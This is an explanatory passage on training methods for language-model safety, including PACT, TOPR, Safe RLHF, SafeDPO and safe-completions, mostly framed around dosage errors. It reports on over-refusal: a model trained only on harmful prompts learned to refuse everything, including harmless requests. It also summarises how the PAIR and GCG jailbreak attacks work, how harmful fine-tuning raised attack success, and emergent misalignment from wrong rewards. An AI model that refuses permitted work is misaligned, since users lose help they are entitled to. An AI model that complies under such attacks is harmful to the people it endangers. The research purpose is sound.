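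None of these tests measured safety, where confidence could be a bad basis for weights. If a model gives the correct dose, "4", a probability of only 0.05 and "8" the rest, ordinary fine-tuning pulls it towards "4" with a strength of 0.95. DFT reduces the pull to 0.0475, so it corrects the confident overdose with a twentieth of the strength. SCALE could make such a model more confident in "8". In the simplified case Li and colleagues analyse, greater certainty helps only if the model already favours the right answer.

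### Protecting a few decisive tokens

Another approach is to identify the tokens most important to safe behaviour. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained model with its counterpart without safety training on harmful requests, and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but", which are common in refusals.

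They then adjusted these tokens in the untrained model. Raising the tokens' scores cut the rate at which harmful requests succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens increased it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect. This shows that a few tokens can control refusal, but not whether the model would still answer harmless questions with those scores raised.

Their training method, PACT, penalizes changes during fine-tuning to the relative probabilities of these 50 tokens, compared with the original safety-trained model. To test it, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, 7% of harmful requests in the HarmBench test succeeded.

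| Fine-tuning task | Harmful requests that succeed: ordinary loss | Harmful requests that succeed: PACT | Task accuracy: ordinary loss | Task accuracy: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Judging sentiment | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| Sorting news | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

The focus on 50 tokens explains less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, 73% of harmful requests succeeded with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, and 69% succeeded when the penalty covered only the 50 tokens. Weighting those tokens by importance lowered the rate to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference predictions. The original model is normally given the harmful request and the start of the harmful answer, which weakens its tendency to refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in its predictions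 from the answer so far without the request.

PACT preserves a model's tendency to refuse, so it is unlikely to help with the paracetamol question, which the model should answer and where the danger is that it gets a digit wrong.

### Pushing away from bad answers

If nonnegative weights cannot push a bad answer's probability down, one could give that answer a weight of −1. But the push does not weaken as the answer becomes less likely. Each step lowers the answer's score by 0.8 when its probability is 0.2, and by 0.998 when its probability is 0.002. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that driving a single bad answer's probability towards zero can improve the objective without limit, and that this eventually ruins the model.

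Reward-weighted fine-tuning avoids this by weighting each answer with a positive reward in proportion to that reward and giving the rest zero weight. Training is stable, but the model learns only by copying the remaining answers and learns nothing directly from its failures.

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, keeps the bad answers and tapers the push. Let $\mu$ be the probability of an answer under the model that generated it and $\pi$ its probability now. Good answers keep their full weight, while TOPR multiplies the push against a bad answer by

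$$\min\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu},\ 1\right)$$

For an answer whose probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.002, this factor is 0.01. The push is therefore strong while the model still tends to give the bad answer and fades as the model stops giving it.

Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school maths problems, reusing stored answers for many updates. Plain negative weights made the model much worse as training went on. DPO did better but fell well short of TOPR. They also note that the DPO loss can improve while the good answer becomes less probable, as long as the bad answer's probability falls further. With several rounds of training and careful data selection, TOPR brought 8-billion-parameter models up to the level of a 70-billion-parameter one.

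TOPR's formula also multiplies each update by the size of the reward, so a lethal answer could count 100 times as much as a clumsy one. But the experiments did not test this, because they used maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (Padarha, 2025) trains a small student model on eight answers per question from a larger teacher, using both reward weights and a penalty on wrong answers. The weights rise exponentially with an answer's reward, so even the worst answer gets a small positive weight and the student still learns to imitate it. The separate penalty, $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average probability of a wrong answer's tokens, pushes the student away from that answer. The penalty falls to zero as $p$ does, so lowering $p$ cannot reduce the loss indefinitely.

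The student scored 91.5% on school maths, compared with 72.9% for a student that copied only the teacher's best answers. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored lower, at 23.6% compared with 30.1%. The weights, the penalty and the number of answers all differed between the two students, so we can't tell which of them raised the maths score or lowered the knowledge score.

### Copying safe answers or practising with a reward

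In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Software can also provide the reward, for instance by checking a sum or classifying an answer as harmful. In either case the model writes its own answers during training, so if it tends to recommend 8 grams, that mistake appears and can receive a low reward, even if no reference answer mentions it.

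Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most closely controlled comparison on safety, in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, using about 3,600 examples. They then trained versions of this model by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and matched computing power. The supervised version learned to copy eight answers per prompt from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement-learning version wrote eight answers of its own per prompt, and software scored them for safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones.

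Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless training prompts. The figures below are for versions trained on equal numbers of each. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the harmful request. In the GCG attack, an algorithm uses the target model's internals to find a string of text that makes that model comply.

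| | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR: attacks resisted when the model finished its reasoning | 94.5% | 73.0% |
| GCG: attacks resisted when the model finished its reasoning | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| GCG: attacks resisted when it did not | 83.8% | 78.9% |
| GCG: answers in which the model finished its reasoning | 68.7% | 91.9% |

The GCG attack disrupted the reasoning of the reinforcement-learning version more often, but that version was still safer in both cases.

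As in driving, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice. DPO used the same reward scores but no fresh answers from the model, and it did worse than reinforcement learning. This suggests that practice accounts for part of reinforcement learning's advantage. The results also come from one small model.

Fine-tuning on another model's answers may improve safety more in some models than in others. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two models on the same safety examples from DeepSeek-R1. A model related to DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.39 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, while an unrelated one, IBM's Granite, gained 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, which left less room for improvement, but it also finished below the other model. Reinforcement learning gave more consistent gains across the model families they tested.

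#### The reward still has to cover the danger

When Kim and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising and the answers became very short. The model had learned to refuse everything, including harmless requests, much like the car that stays parked. Mixing in harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness prevented this.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder form of the trade-off. Reinforcement learning for safety raised a language model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the fine-tuned version, but reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage of training recovered most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals.

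Rewarding a model for the wrong thing can be worse than training it to copy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers on narrow subjects produced broadly harmful behaviour.

Cho and colleagues analyse the case where the reward ignores safety. With a penalty for departing from the original model, training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential factor, as described earlier. If $m$ is that factor and $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the share of safe answers changes by

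$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, m)}{\mathbb{E}[m]}$$

where both terms are averages under the original model. If reward and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If a reward for confident answers happens to favour the ones that leave out warnings, safety falls. A reward without a term for harm can therefore preserve safety, but it improves safety only by luck.

### Human preferences can miss severity too

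Reinforcement learning from human feedback does not fully solve the original problem. People can see that an overdose is a worse error than a synonym, but each label they give, like the driving pairs described earlier, records only which answer is better, not by how much.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the size of a difference from how often people agree about it. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefers the first answer, the difference in reward is

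$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 99 annotators in 100 prefer clear wording to garbled wording, but only 95 in 100 prefer the correct dose to an overdose, because five don't notice the wrong digit. The reward model learns a larger reward difference for the wording (4.6) than for the dose (2.9). Agreement measures how easy a fault is to see, which may have little to do with how much harm it does. If everyone agrees on both pairs, the data contain no difference in severity. DPO has the same problem.

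### Giving harm its own score

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced *Safe RLHF*, which collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, one model then learns a reward $r$ from the first set and another learns a cost $c$ from the second. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, training solves

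$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $d$ is the limit on cost. An annotator no longer has to weigh a helpful tone against a dangerous dose in one choice.

However, the cost model still learns largely from pairs of answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when both answers are harmless, the comparison forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. Annotators also mark each answer as harmful or not, but eight answers provide only eight marks and up to 28 comparisons, so the comparisons outweigh the marks. The paper instead trains a separate harm classifier.

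The limit also applies to an average. Suppose safe answers have a negative cost and the limit is zero. If 99 answers cost −1 each and one costs 50, the average is −0.49, so the model passes despite the one dangerous answer. The high-confidence method makes it more certain that a trained model meets its limit, but that limit is still on the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, requiring the model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. Versions that gave extra weight to the costliest answers, including one based on CVaR, compared favourably with Safe RLHF for harmlessness on unfamiliar prompts. They still rely on a learned cost, so an overdose that the cost model rates as mild would not be among the costliest answers.

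*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the cost model and aims to give unsafe answers a probability of zero. Its data mark each answer only as safe or unsafe. If people preferred the unsafe answer in a pair, the method reverses the preference, and if both answers are unsafe, it discards the pair. The method is simple and improved safety in the paper's tests, but it ignores how unsafe an answer is. An answer that recommends 5 grams of paracetamol and one that recommends 40 would both count as unsafe, so the method would discard the pair and the model would learn nothing from it.

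Sometimes annotators grade severity, but the training label does not preserve it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts score the severity and likelihood of each accident from 1 to 5 for *GuardianBench*, a test of household robots. An instruction counts as unsafe if the product of the two scores is at least 9, and the benchmark discards hazardous instructions that score lower. It therefore drops the worst possible accident at the lowest likelihood, which scores $5 \times 1 = 5$, but keeps a moderate accident with moderate likelihood, which scores $3 \times 3 = 9$.

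OpenAI's "safe-completion" training keeps some of the grading by severity. The method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. For a dangerous question, full instructions might score $1 \times 0 = 0$, an answer with slightly too much detail $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and a safe overview $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. Training therefore favors a mild violation over a severe one, and a safe, useful answer over either.

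Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe-completion training and one trained to either comply or refuse. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The share of clearly unsafe answers was 33% lower with safe-completion training, and reviewers found that model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the other model. An automatic grader also rated the remaining unsafe answers as less severe. Unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour increased slightly, though Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor.

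This is the most direct evidence that training can make a language model's failures milder as well as rarer. The two models differed in their whole approach to safety training, so the graded score may not explain all of the improvement. The lowest score is also zero, and any severe or clear-cut violation gets it, so the reward does not distinguish an answer that could injure one person from one that could kill thousands.
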